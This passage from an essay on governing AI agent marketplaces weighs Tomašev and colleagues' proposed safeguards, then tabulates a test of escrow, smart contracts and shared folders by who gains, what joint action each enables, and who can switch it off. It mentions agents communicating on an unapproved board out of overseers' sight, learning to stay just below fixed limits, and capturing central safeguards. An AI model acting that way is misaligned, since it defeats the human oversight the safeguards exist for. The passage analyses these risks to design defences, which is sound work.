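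That argument depends on agents doing business where overseers can see it, and the unapproved message board suggests they may not. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. A market is useful only if its agents can affect the real world, but every connection that lets them do so could also let them cause harm there. Agents may make decisions faster than people can review them. They may also learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some limits secret, much as auditors don't announce what they will check.

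Competition can also discourage safety checks. The checks take time and computing power, so a safer agent may lose business to one that skips them, and a market that requires them could lose users to a less strict one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, and they want international standards so that dangerous agents can't move to a market with weaker rules. Many of their proposed measures don't yet exist in a usable form.

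The strongest reason to build safeguards anyway is that companies will probably build the riskier half of the system even if nobody builds the safeguards. Refusing to fund an escrow service with safeguards won't keep agents from trading if one without them is available. Infrastructure with entry checks and limits is likely to give dangerous groups less help than infrastructure without them.

This reasoning doesn't apply to everything called infrastructure. If a device would not exist without a particular project, the people running the project are responsible for whatever the device makes possible. Tomašev and colleagues' own account implies that friction gives people time, so anyone proposing a protocol that removes friction should have to show what the protocol adds in return.

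### A test for a single device

The effects differ so much between mechanisms that it makes more sense to judge each one separately than to judge infrastructure as a whole. Anyone deciding whether to build one can ask who gains from it, what it lets agents do together that they couldn't do before, and who can switch it off.

Designers can find out who gains by running the same tasks with and without the device and giving participants agents of different strength. They should report each group's gain as well as the average, and include people who don't take part, such as the customers of two sellers that have signed a contract. If weak agents gain less than strong ones, designers can try standard terms or a cap on payments before giving up the device.

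New joint actions that a device makes possible are harder to predict, so a search for them should start with the device's most harmful plausible use. Designers could ask a group of agents to attempt that use in simulation, with and without the device. A single agent with the group's total computing budget should attempt it too, because otherwise the effect of extra computation could be mistaken for the effect of cooperation.

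An off switch is useful only if someone can operate it in time. It should be able to exclude a single agent as well as stop the whole system, and people need to know who controls it and who that person answers to. The table applies the test to four devices. The answers are judgements based on how each device works, since nobody has yet tested the devices this way.

| Device | Who gains | New joint action | Who can switch it off |
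|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace escrow with standard terms | Both sides of a trade, including those with weak agents | Strangers can trade, including in stolen goods if nobody checks | The marketplace |
| Smart contract that nobody can cancel | Mostly whoever writes better terms | Agents can make binding promises, price agreements and threats | Nobody |
| Shared folder for agents' work | The owners of the agents that have access | A group can solve problems that no member can | Whoever hosts the folder |
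| Public list of unpaid judgments | Honest traders and victims of cheating | Traders can jointly refuse to deal with a cheat | The arbitration service that runs it |

The marketplace escrow does better on this test than the contract that nobody can cancel, because a marketplace can reject a suspicious deal, limit its size and identify the parties afterwards. Both hold money until somebody meets a condition, and their models, payments and trades could be identical.

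A switch also creates risks. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture the central systems that govern a market and turn off its safeguards or use them against others. For example, an escrow operator could falsely claim an emergency to freeze a competitor's payments. It would be safer to let the operator stop new deals immediately but require an independent arbiter's approval before it withholds payments for existing deals.
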